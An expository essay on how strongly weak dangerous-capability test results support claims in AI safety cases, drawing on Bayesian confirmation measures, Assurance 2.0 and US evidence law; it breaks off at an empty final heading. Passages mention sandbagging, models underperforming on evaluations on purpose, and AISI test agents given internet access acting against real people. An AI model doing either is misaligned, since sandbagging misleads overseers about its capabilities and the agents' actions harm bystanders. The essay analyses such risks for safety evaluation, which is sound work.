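# Evidentiary thresholds for weak results in AI safety cases

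## Safety cases, capability tests and weak results

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous skills before release. Suppose a company gives a new model forty exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, and the model fails thirty-six of them. That result is nearly useless by itself. The company wants to conclude that the model will give criminals no serious help, which requires several further steps. The test result may support that conclusion strongly, slightly or hardly at all.

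This sort of test, called a dangerous-capability evaluation, checks whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Developers attach consequences to the results. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three fields that the company tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) and sets two thresholds. "High" marks a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" marks one that could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High, so a low score can save a company a lot of work.

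### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and aviation, the railways and other dangerous industries followed. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which likewise limits the case to one application and environment and requires it to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

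A safety case has four parts. The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, for instance that a model gives an amateur no significant help in attacking a power station. The evidence consists of things a reviewer can check, such as scores, transcripts and the reports of outside experts. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge from what we know to the claim under investigation. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case for a model that anyone with a free account can reach over the internet. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and the developer has to write a new case once the model improves beyond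 that allowance.

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out, but a folder of test scores is not a safety case without an argument for why the scores should reassure anyone. Buhl and colleagues also place the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the case shows otherwise. A result that leaves the question of safety roughly where it stood therefore doesn't help the developer meet that burden.

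The developer normally writes the safety case. A reviewer inside or outside the company then examines it, and someone with authority (senior managers, a board, a regulator) uses it to decide whether to go ahead with, for example, releasing a model or beginning a training run. In some industries, one regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

The practice is new in AI, and much of the testing still happens inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese financial reporter 卜 describes the review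 process, in which a second staff member writes a dissenting report, the training team has to answer it, and each senior leader on the panel can veto the run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. OpenAI also engaged four outside assessors that month. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they had less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

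Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety engineers traditionally develop a safety case alongside the system, from early design to retirement, whereas the AI literature mostly treats it as a justification that a developer assembles shortly before release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and the fact that it did not crash in testing is only one part of its safety case. If they are right about current practice, AI safety cases depend far more on final tests than safety cases in other fields do, so it is more important to know how strong a conclusion each test can support.

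### The inability argument

The most common safety argument based on tests is the inability argument, in which a developer claims that a model is safe because it lacks the capability the harm requires, even with every safeguard switched off. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked one out in detail for cyber misuse in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They chose inability because it is the simplest argument and developers were already relying on it, often implicitly.

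The template starts from the harm and works down to something a tester can measure. It first divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which a developer can list from past experience, and novel ones, which the developer may not be able to foresee. For the conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with no technical expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. To make this possible, the system would have to raise that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker. The developer has to examine at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system too weak for basic attacks is unlikely to enable sophisticated ones.

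No responsible tester would test a model's ability to attack a power grid on a real one, so the next step down is a proxy task, a safe or measurable stand-in for the dangerous activity. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. These are easy to grade because the solver either finds the string or does not. The score also needs a baseline, which the developer ideally gets by watching non-experts and apprentices attempt the same exercises with only internet search to help them.

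Return to the company with its forty exercises, and suppose that apprentices solve fifteen of them on average. The model's four successes fall well short. To get from there to safety, the company now has to climb back up the chain:

- From the score to the model's real ability at the exercises. This holds only if the testers brought out the best performance the model can give.
- From the exercises to the real activity. The exercises must predict success at finding and exploiting flaws in actual infrastructure, and the apprentice's score must be the right place for the bar.
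- From this one risk model to conventional cyberattacks in general. The developer must have found every risk model that matters.

Each step can fail even if the score is accurate. Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For example, commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to pick exercises the model does badly on. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, so the developer's list of risk models may be incomplete.

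The template offers three pieces of evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks: monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a procedure for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. The objection seems right. Planning to watch for new kinds of attack is a sensible precaution, but a developer would want the same plan whether or not the attacks were coming, so the plan isn't evidence that the risk is absent.

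Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that treating claims as binary is another simplification. A claim with adequate support counts as wholly true, although in practice a developer will be much more confident in some claims than in others. They suggest assigning probabilities to the claims and propagating them up through the structure.

Inability arguments also stop working once models improve enough. Buhl and colleagues expected this in 2024, and cyber capabilities may be approaching that point. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August on preliminary evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might meet the company's Critical threshold. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its capabilities. Those arguments also depend on tests, so they face the same difficulty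 over how strong the tests are.

### Weak results and where they come from

A weak result is one that is only slightly more likely if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless model would solve an exercise once in a hundred attempts and a dangerous model once in ten, with each attempt independent of the rest. The harmless model would fail two attempts in a row 98 per cent of the time, and the dangerous model 81 per cent of the time. Two failures therefore favour the safety claim only slightly. The standard measure of that support is the likelihood ratio, which is the first percentage divided by the second, or about 1.2.

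The evidence in this example is weak because there are too few trials, which is the easiest problem to fix. In fifty trials, the harmless model would fail every time with a probability of about 60 per cent, and the dangerous one with a probability of about 0.5 per cent, so simply repeating the test can produce strong evidence for one over the other.

Repeating a test does not help if the task is unlike the real activity. In a capture-the-flag exercise, solvers know that a flaw exists and are told when they succeed. Real intruders have neither advantage, but they may have months to spend and a choice of targets. Goemans and colleagues add that skills interact, so separate scores for finding flaws and for exploiting them may not capture what a model can do with both. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in November 2026 that results can shift with formatting choices as small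 as the order of the answer options, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

Making a test more realistic can also make it less safe. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AISI gave AI agents internet access, to match the tools an attacker would have, and some of the agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access. The decision seems reasonable, but a test that withholds an attacker's usual tools resembles a real attack less, so an agent's failure in it is slightly weaker evidence that the agent lacks dangerous capabilities.

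A third source of weakness is that the model may not have shown its ability. Drawing out that ability is called elicitation, and it includes careful prompting, tools such as a web browser, and extra training on examples of the task. Any of these can raise a score greatly, so failure after an afternoon of prompting is much weaker evidence of inability than failure after weeks of effort. Even thorough testers may draw out less than a hostile state that can train the model on its own unpublished collection of software flaws. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely in the models of 2024, but Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats it as a real possibility, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

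Finally, a result may fit several explanations equally well. Goemans and colleagues note that no release of a language model up to 2024 had led to novel cyberattacks. This could be because the models could not devise any, because capable criminals had not yet tried, or because victims had failed to recognise the attacks. Counting further months without an attack does little to separate these explanations, so the developer needs an observation that would be more likely under one than under the others. AISI makes a similar point about red teams, groups that try to break a system's protections on the developer's behalf. A red team may fail because the protections are good or because the team is poor, so its failure is trustworthy evidence of good protections only if the developer can show that the team had the skill and the incentive to succeed.

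These sources overlap in practice. For example, poor elicitation is also a rival explanation of a low score. Distinguishing them is still useful because their remedies differ, and a developer that answers every doubt by running more trials will mostly spend money on the wrong problem.

### What a weak result is not

A result is "weak" if it gives little support to a claim, regardless of how well the model performed, so a low score can be strong evidence.

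A weak result is also different from an irrelevant one, which is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Suppose the company reports that its model refuses nearly all requests for help with hacking. This is useful evidence for a claim about safeguards, but almost useless for an inability argument, which assumes there are no safeguards, because a model may refuse whether or not it can do the work.

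A weak result is also different from a false one, because it may be completely accurate. If a faulty grading script marked correct solutions as failures, the score of four out of forty is wrong, and the company should correct it or throw it away. Independent review of the test can catch such errors, but it cannot make a weak result stronger.

The most damaging mistake is to confuse a weak result with a strong result for a narrower claim. If the company repeats its forty exercises many times and the model keeps failing, it has strong evidence that this model, with these tools and prompts, scores below an apprentice on this set of exercises. The same data may be weak evidence that the model cannot help an amateur attack a power station. A reader who sees a large sample and a tight margin of error should therefore ask which claim they support, because a precise result for the narrow claim does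 not make the broad one equally certain.

Three questions remain for the company with the thirty-six failures. How strongly does the result support the claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous? May the company use the result in its safety case at all, despite its flaws? Does the safety case as a whole justify releasing the model?

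## Measuring how strongly a result supports a claim

A reviewer's confidence in a claim doesn't show how strongly the test results support it. Suppose a reviewer has read a company's test results and is now 93 per cent sure that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If the reviewer was already 90 per cent sure, perhaps because the model is small and its predecessors were harmless, the results raised that confidence by only three percentage points. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) draws the same distinction for safety cases in general, between confidence in a claim and confidence that the evidence justifies it. Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, and it requires reviewers to weigh the evidence and search for defeaters.

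### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability that a reviewer gives a claim before seeing a result, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two and is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 90 per cent equals odds of 9 to 1.

Write C for the claim and E for the result. In its usual form, the rule is P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E), where P(C | E) means the probability of C given E. The same formula holds for "not C". Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves:

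P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The reviewer supplies the prior odds, and the result affects the posterior odds only through the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a model has a 90 per cent prior probability of lacking some dangerous capability, and a test finds no sign of it. The test finds no sign of the capability 95 per cent of the time in a model without it, and 60 per cent of the time in a model with it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or 1.58. The odds that the model lacks the capability therefore rise from 9:1 to 14.25:1, which is a probability of 93.4 per cent.

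In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 900 lack the capability, and 855 of those show nothing. The other 100 have it, and 60 of those also show nothing. Of the 915 models that show nothing, 855 (93.4 per cent) lack the capability, but 60 of the 100 dangerous models go undetected.

Now suppose the test misses a capable model only 5 per cent of the time. The ratio becomes 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and the posterior is 99.4 per cent. Only five of the hundred dangerous models pass.

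A harmless model would almost certainly show nothing, and this is equally likely on both tests. A developer who reports only that probability has given half of the ratio, and that half doesn't separate the good test from the poor one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, which they call the counterclaim. They also think people usually find it easier to estimate the probability of a concrete observation given a claim than the probability of the claim itself. For example, a tester who knows the exercises can at least reason about how often a skilled model would fail them.

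The posterior is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. A sceptic who starts at 50 per cent and sees the good test find nothing ends at 95 per cent, close to where the first reviewer ended after the poor test. Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby use a textbook case in which a disease affects 1 per cent of people and a test catches every case but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, yet the patient's chance of having the disease is only about 9 per cent. Most people guess far higher. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people are instead judging how much the result supports the diagnosis, and that their instinct about this is sound.

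### Four measures of support

Philosophers have proposed many formulas for the support that evidence gives a claim, known as confirmation measures. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, of which four matter most here:

- Keynes's measure (1921) is the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior.
- Eells's measure (1982) is the posterior minus the prior.
- Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It comes from the codebreaking that I. J. Good and Alan Turing did in the Second World War.
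- Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure (1952) is P(E | C) − P(E | not C), divided by P(E | C) + P(E | not C). It runs from −1 to 1.

All four are positive when a result favours the claim, zero when it is irrelevant and negative when it counts against the claim. The first two rows below show the two tests just described. The other rows show the poor test applied to models with lower priors. Logarithms are to base 10.

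| Prior | Capable model shows nothing | Posterior | Keynes | Eells | Good | Kemeny–Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 93.4% | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 5% | 99.4% | 0.043 | 0.094 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 60% | 61.3% | 0.088 | 0.113 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 60% | 15.0% | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

With the prior fixed at 90 per cent, all four measures rank the good test above the poor one, but they no longer agree once the prior changes. Keynes's and Eells's measures both give the poor test at a prior of 50 per cent a higher score than the good test at a prior of 90 per cent, because a reviewer who is already 90 per cent sure can gain at most ten percentage points of confidence. At that prior, even a perfect test could score at most 0.10 on Eells's measure or 0.046 on Keynes's.

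Keynes's and Eells's measures also conflict with each other. When the prior drops from 50 to 10 per cent, the poor test's score doubles on Keynes's measure but falls by more than half on Eells's, because a rise in probability from 10 to 15 per cent is large in proportional terms but small in absolute terms.

Neither Good's measure nor Kemeny and Oppenheim's depends on the prior. Both rise with the likelihood ratio r, so they rank results in the same order. They differ for very strong evidence, because Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure equals (r − 1) / (r + 1) and so levels off near 1. Raising r from 19 to 199 adds a full point to Good's measure but moves Kemeny and Oppenheim's only from 0.90 to 0.99.

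The likelihood ratio and the two measures built on it seem better for judging a test, because an optimist and a sceptic who disagree about the model can still agree that the test's likelihood ratio is 1.58. Keynes's and Eells's measures show how much the result changed a particular reviewer's confidence. None of these measures shows how much testing the estimates are based on, and a decision-maker may reasonably set a separate requirement for that.

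Bloomfield and Rushby are fairly unconcerned that the measures disagree, arguing that builders of safety cases usually look for strong support and that the measures are likely to agree when support is strong. This is less reassuring when the prior is high, because a threshold on Keynes's measure that suits a prior of 50 per cent could be impossible to meet at 90 per cent.

They also think it is useful to have several measures, because each requires the reviewer to make different judgements. A reviewer can calculate Keynes's measure as the posterior divided by the prior or as P(E | C) divided by P(E), and the two answers must match. Suppose a reviewer puts the prior at 90 per cent and the posterior at 97 per cent, and also thinks that a harmless model shows nothing 95 per cent of the time and models in general 91.5 per cent of the time. The first pair gives a ratio of 1.08 and the second gives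 1.04, so at least one of the four figures is wrong. Good's measure is also useful because a reviewer can't compute it without considering how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper, engineers need to show that their test oracle, the procedure that decides whether a system has passed each test, is sound. Their evidence is that it worked well on the previous version of the system, which seems fairly strong until a critic asks whether the requirements have changed. If they have, the oracle's good record is just as likely whether or not it can handle the new requirements, so Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is zero.

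### One result, two claims

Every measure in the table depends on both the result and the claim. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) criticise three techniques that ask analysts to rate a piece of evidence on its own. The same evidence may support one claim better than another, so a rating only makes sense for a specific claim.

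The difference can be very large. Suppose the company has repeated its hacking exercises so often that a model that cannot do them fails 98 per cent of the time, and a model that can do them fails 2 per cent of the time. Failure then has a likelihood ratio of 49 for the narrow claim that this model cannot do these exercises.

The broad claim is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Suppose that 97 per cent of models without the capability cannot do the exercises, and that 60 per cent of models with it cannot do them either, because real attacks call for different skills. A harmless model then has about a 95 per cent chance of failing the test, and a dangerous one has about a 60 per cent chance. The ratio is 1.6, about the same as for the poor test above.

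With more repetition, the ratio for the narrow claim can grow without limit, but the ratio for the broad claim cannot exceed 97 / 60, or about 1.62. This assumes that the score bears on the broad claim only through the model's ability to do the exercises. The company needs different exercises to raise the ratio for the broad claim further.

Bloomfield and Rushby structure a safety case so that evidence first supports a claim about "something measured", which describes what the evidence is. A further step, backed by a theory that reviewers can examine, leads to a claim about "something useful", which describes what the evidence means. They judge how strongly the evidence supports the useful claim, and reviewers can accept that claim as a premise once the support is strong enough.

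In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force studied damage to bombers that had returned from missions. These planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the sample included only planes that had come home, the data supported the claim that a plane can survive heavy damage to its fuselage, not the claim that the fuselage needed the armour. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the parts with fewer holes.

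A developer can also choose how broad a claim to make. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. It contrasts a strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, with a weaker claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is below some limit. The same evidence may justify more confidence in the weaker claim, but this doesn't help the developer if the decision depends on the stronger one.

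### The dispute over the numbers

One objection to this calculation is that the 60 per cent will often be an expert's estimate, because nobody has a hundred dangerous models to run through the test.

Graydon and Holloway make the most thorough case for this objection. They examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which keep doubt separate from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Many of the papers relied on expert judgement for their inputs, but none gave substantial evidence that the resulting figures were trustworthy.

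One experiment suggests that people's judgements of how strongly a result supports a claim can be inconsistent. Cyra and Górski, who designed one of the techniques for making these judgements, asked 31 master's students to rate steps in arguments on a five-point scale and later to repeat some of the ratings. A student's first and second ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the kind of argument. Experienced engineers might be more consistent, but the experiment did not include any.

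Graydon and Holloway also constructed examples in which nine of the techniques gave implausible answers. In one, a safety argument covers 21 hazards and has good evidence that engineers have dealt with each. When they lowered the rating for one hazard's evidence from 0.80 to 0.05, the calculated support for the whole system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. It fell to 0.08 when they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system. They worry that decision-makers will trust such figures because they look precise, and they place the burden of proof on the people who propose the techniques.

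Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively. Some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) describes a language intended to address such concerns. Reviewers express their confidence in words, and a program translates the words into fuzzy sets, which have gradual rather than sharp boundaries. Reviewers don't have to choose between 60 and 65 per cent, but their choice of word is still a personal judgement.

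Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, accept that confidence is subjective. They want assessors to reach their figures by consensus and rational methods, and they do not present the results as measured frequencies. They also see dangers in expressing confidence in words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, and the confusion contributed to a major strategic failure. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that numbers have done harm too, most notably before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when managers relied on quantitative estimates that understated the risk while engineers had serious concerns about the seals.

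They answer the counterexamples by changing the order of work. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and deal with the defeaters, and only then calculate confidence. A hazard with almost worthless evidence would fail the first check, so nobody would average it with twenty good ones. They also consider the relabelling example contrived, because in a sensible case the confidence in each part would depend on how the engineers divided the whole.

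Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend two of their earlier methods for general use. One multiplied the confidence in each part of an argument, and the other added up the doubts. Barrett and colleagues tried both on a fragment of the cyber case with only seven components, and found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole required 99.3 per cent in every part. Bloomfield and Rushby now say that these methods always produce very low confidence in the top-level claim and take little account of how the argument works.

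Bloomfield and Rushby's reply deals with the counterexamples better than with the inputs. Checking the logic first prevents some absurd totals, but it doesn't establish whether a capable model would show nothing 60 per cent of the time or 20 per cent. Consensus doesn't settle that either, since experts can share a mistake. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of pooling expert estimates, which would make the figures easier to reproduce. But Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that reproducibility isn't enough, because a technique that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable and measures nothing. They wanted experiments on whether typical analysts reach trustworthy figures, but Bloomfield and Rushby answer mainly with arguments and worked examples.

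Much of the disagreement disappears if the numbers play a smaller role. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that reviewers weigh evidence mostly in qualitative terms and use figures for "what if" experiments that sharpen those judgements. They do not want any particular score to be a rigid pass mark.

In the 90 per cent example, suppose the expert's 60 per cent estimate could be wrong by 20 points either way. At 40 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 2.4 and the posterior is 95.5 per cent. At 80 per cent, they are 1.2 and 91.4 per cent. The test is weak across the whole range, so a rough guess is enough to show this. The strength of the good test depends much more on an accurate estimate. If its 5 per cent is really 20, the ratio falls from 19 to 4.75, and the number of dangerous models that pass rises from five in a hundred to twenty. A developer who claims strong support therefore needs much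 better grounds for that figure than a critic needs for calling the first test weak.

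## Admitting evidence and judging it sufficient

On the figures above, the company's repeated failures multiply the odds that its model lacks the dangerous capability by only about 1.6. The company still has to decide whether to include such a weak result in its safety case, and a reviewer has to decide how much the case can rely on it. Courts make these two decisions separately. A judge decides whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence before anyone decides whether all the evidence together proves the case.

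### Relevance and sufficiency in American courts

U.S. federal courts require very little for evidence to count as relevant. Under Rule 401 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the outcome. Any likelihood ratio other than 1 meets the first condition. The drafting committee's note gives the example of a defendant who bought a revolver shortly before a fatal shooting. Most people who buy revolvers never shoot anyone, so the purchase proves little, but it is somewhat more likely if the defendant is guilty.

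The committee thought any stricter test would be "unworkable and unrealistic". It quoted McCormick, a standard work on evidence: "A brick is not a wall." The textbook section *§ 9.03 "Relevancy" Defined* makes the same point with baseball, where a team can score from three singles without a home run. A stricter test would confuse admissibility (whether a court may consider a piece of evidence at all) with sufficiency (whether all the evidence together justifies a decision). One appellant made this mistake by arguing that evidence should be inadmissible unless it could establish a disputed fact alone. The court replied that sufficiency applies only once all the bricks are in place and "the wall itself is tested", a reply the Hawaii State Legislature quotes in its commentary on the state's Rule 401.

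Some evidence is relevant only if another fact is true. In the committee's example, a spoken warning does not show that someone knew of a danger unless that person heard it. The same can be true of test scores. If the company ran its exercises on an early version of the model and then trained it for another month, the failures are evidence about the released model only if the extra training left the relevant skills mostly unchanged.

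Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or wasting time "substantially" outweigh its value as proof. According to *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"*, the word "substantially" means the rule favours admission. The same text distinguishes evidence that jurors may be unable to weigh rationally from evidence that only takes up too much of the court's time. The committee's note says a judge should first consider milder remedies, such as instructing the jury on how to use the evidence.

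### The stricter test for experts

Expert witnesses face a stricter test because they offer conclusions that jurors cannot easily check. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trial judges must ensure that scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Court considered expert testimony with a gap between the data and the conclusion.

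Robert Joiner was an electrician in Georgia who often put his hands into transformer fluid, some of which contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer and sued the manufacturers. He had smoked for about eight years, but his experts said that the chemicals had contributed. They cited experiments in which infant mice developed a different kind of cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. They also cited four studies of people:

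- At an Italian factory, lung cancer deaths were higher than expected, but the researchers saw no grounds for linking them to exposure in the plant.
- At a Monsanto plant, the increase was not statistically significant.
- In Norway, the workers had been in contact with a mineral oil, and the study did not mention PCBs.
- In Japan, the people exposed to PCBs had also eaten toxic rice oil.

The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, and Joiner lost before his case reached a jury. The Supreme Court held that a court may conclude that there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered", and that the judge had acted within her discretion. It left open a separate question about two related chemicals.

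Justice Stevens dissented in part. He agreed that each study was unpersuasive by itself, but the experts had weighed all of them together, while the trial judge had examined them one at a time. Stevens noted that the Environmental Protection Agency uses the experts' method to assess chemical risks, though with a somewhat different threshold from the one a trial requires.

His objection has some force, because the note to Rule 401 warns against expecting each piece of evidence to prove the whole case. The majority replied only that the studies were insufficient "whether individually or in combination". This reply is more convincing for the mouse studies than for the human ones. A hundred more experiments on infant mice would not have shown that the results applied to electricians, just as a hundred more capture-the-flag exercises would not show that results on practice systems apply to power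 stations. The four human studies, however, had different flaws, so each might have made up for some of what the others lacked.

Rule 702 now contains the stricter test. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case. The committee's reporter, who helped draft the current wording, explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury. The amendment put the standard of proof into the rule so that judges would apply it.

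An expert who passes this test may still fail to prove anything. In *Daubert*, the Court expected lawyers to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence through cross-examination and contrary evidence. It added that a judge can end the case if the evidence for one side is too weak for a reasonable juror to accept.

### Three thresholds for a safety case

A safety case needs a counterpart to each of these stages. A result meets the relevance threshold and enters the record if, as in Rule 401, it makes some claim in the case more or less probable. The premise threshold applies to leaf claims, which sit at the bottom of the argument and rest directly on evidence. A leaf claim meets this threshold when reviewers may reason from it as if it were true. The whole case meets the decision threshold if it justifies a particular step, such as releasing the model.

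The company's failures easily meet the relevance threshold. If repeated enough, they also justify accepting the leaf claim that the model cannot do these exercises, but not the broader claim that it lacks the dangerous capability. Even if other evidence established the broader claim, the company would still need to address novel attacks and other risk models before release.

Keeping the threshold for admitting evidence separate from the threshold for judging it sufficient prevents two common errors. The first is discarding a test result because it proves nothing by itself, which may be true but is no reason to exclude it. The second is accepting a developer's reply that "we tested for that" as sufficient, when it shows only that there is relevant evidence.

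### When a claim becomes a premise

Assurance 2.0 has the most developed account of the premise threshold. Once the evidence for a leaf claim is weighty enough, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the claim as simply true and reason from it deductively, so if all the premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

A single number is a poor test for accepting a claim. Suppose reviewers accept any claim with a posterior above 95 per cent. A reviewer who starts at 97 per cent would accept that the model lacks the dangerous capability after a result with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which raises the probability only to 98 per cent. A threshold on the likelihood ratio alone would let in improbable claims, like the diagnosis in the disease example. It seems sensible to require both a high posterior and evidence that could have distinguished the claim from its counterclaim.

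One objection to this step is that it treats a claim with a probability of 95 per cent as certain. This matters little for one claim, but a safety case may have dozens. If a conclusion needs ten independent premises, each with a probability of 95 per cent, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. For twenty premises, it is about 36 per cent. (If the premises tend to be true or false together, the probability could be higher, but never above 95 per cent.) Lawyers call a version of this the conjunction problem. A claimant who must prove two independent facts, and proves each to 60 per cent, appears to win, although the probability that both are true is only 36 per cent.

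Bloomfield and Rushby's first answer is that accepting a premise does not make it certain. They call accepted premises "reasonable or plausible" and say that the conclusion is only reasonable or plausible too. They also require reviewers to know of every remaining doubt, examine it and consciously decide whether it is tolerable. A doubt they judge tolerable can stay, but one that nobody has noticed or dealt with undermines the case.

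Their insistence on deductive steps is a better defence against weak results in particular. In one of their examples, the claim that a testing process is sound rests on three others: that the procedure for judging results is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the engineers tested the actual software. These guarantee the conclusion only if nothing else could have gone wrong, so the argument needs a fourth claim to that effect, called a side claim, with its own evidence. While the case is unfinished, an unsupported side claim can stay in the diagram as a reminder that something is missing.

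In the company's case, "the model cannot do the exercises" does not entail "the model lacks the dangerous capability". The argument also needs the claim that any model with the capability could do the exercises, and on the earlier figures this is false for 60 per cent of such models. Stating that claim explicitly exposes the weakness, because no careful reviewer would accept it. Rounding up the narrow claim about the exercises does no harm here, because the broad claim about the capability cannot follow from it alone.

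So the objection applies mainly to a long list of fairly well supported claims, each of which passes the premise threshold. A weakly supported claim should never reach that threshold. Barrett and colleagues met this problem in their seven-part fragment of a cyber case. By the same arithmetic, 95 per cent confidence in a conclusion with twenty independent premises would require 99.7 per cent confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues suggest that making several different arguments for the same claim might help. Until someone shows that this works, reviewers should record a probability beside each premise they accept and review those figures before the final decision.

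Who applies the threshold also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby leave acceptance to human judgement, and a team with a release date could persuade itself that a doubtful side claim is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby regard confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, as a natural concern in any document written to support a system.

### The case for admitting weak results

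Several weak results with different flaws may together support a claim that none supports alone. The appeals court in Joiner's case called individually inconclusive pieces of evidence the "building blocks of a perfectly reasonable conclusion". A reviewer who discards each result for being weak will not find out whether they support the claim together.

The stronger reason to admit weak results is that a developer who is allowed to leave them out can choose which ones to omit. Nearly every test of an AI model has some flaw that would justify calling its result weak, and people look harder for flaws in results they dislike.

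Suppose a company has ten independent tests, each as poor as the one in the earlier example, on which 95 per cent of harmless models and 60 per cent of capable ones showed nothing. The company reports three tests on which its model showed nothing. If it ran only those three, the results have a combined likelihood ratio of about 4 in favour of safety. If it ran all ten and picked three on which the model showed nothing, the results are almost worthless, with a ratio of 1.01, because a harmless model would nearly always produce at least three such results and a capable model would do so about 99 per cent of the time.

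The seven missing results could reverse the conclusion. If the model showed signs of the capability on four of the ten tests, the full set of results favours the claim that the model is dangerous by about 260 to 1. A reviewer who sees only the three clean reports cannot tell this model from one that the company tested only three times and found harmless each time.

A company allowed to include weak results in its safety case could still report only the favourable ones. It should therefore be required to list every test it ran, including those it abandoned. Ideally it would register each test before seeing the result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

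### The case against

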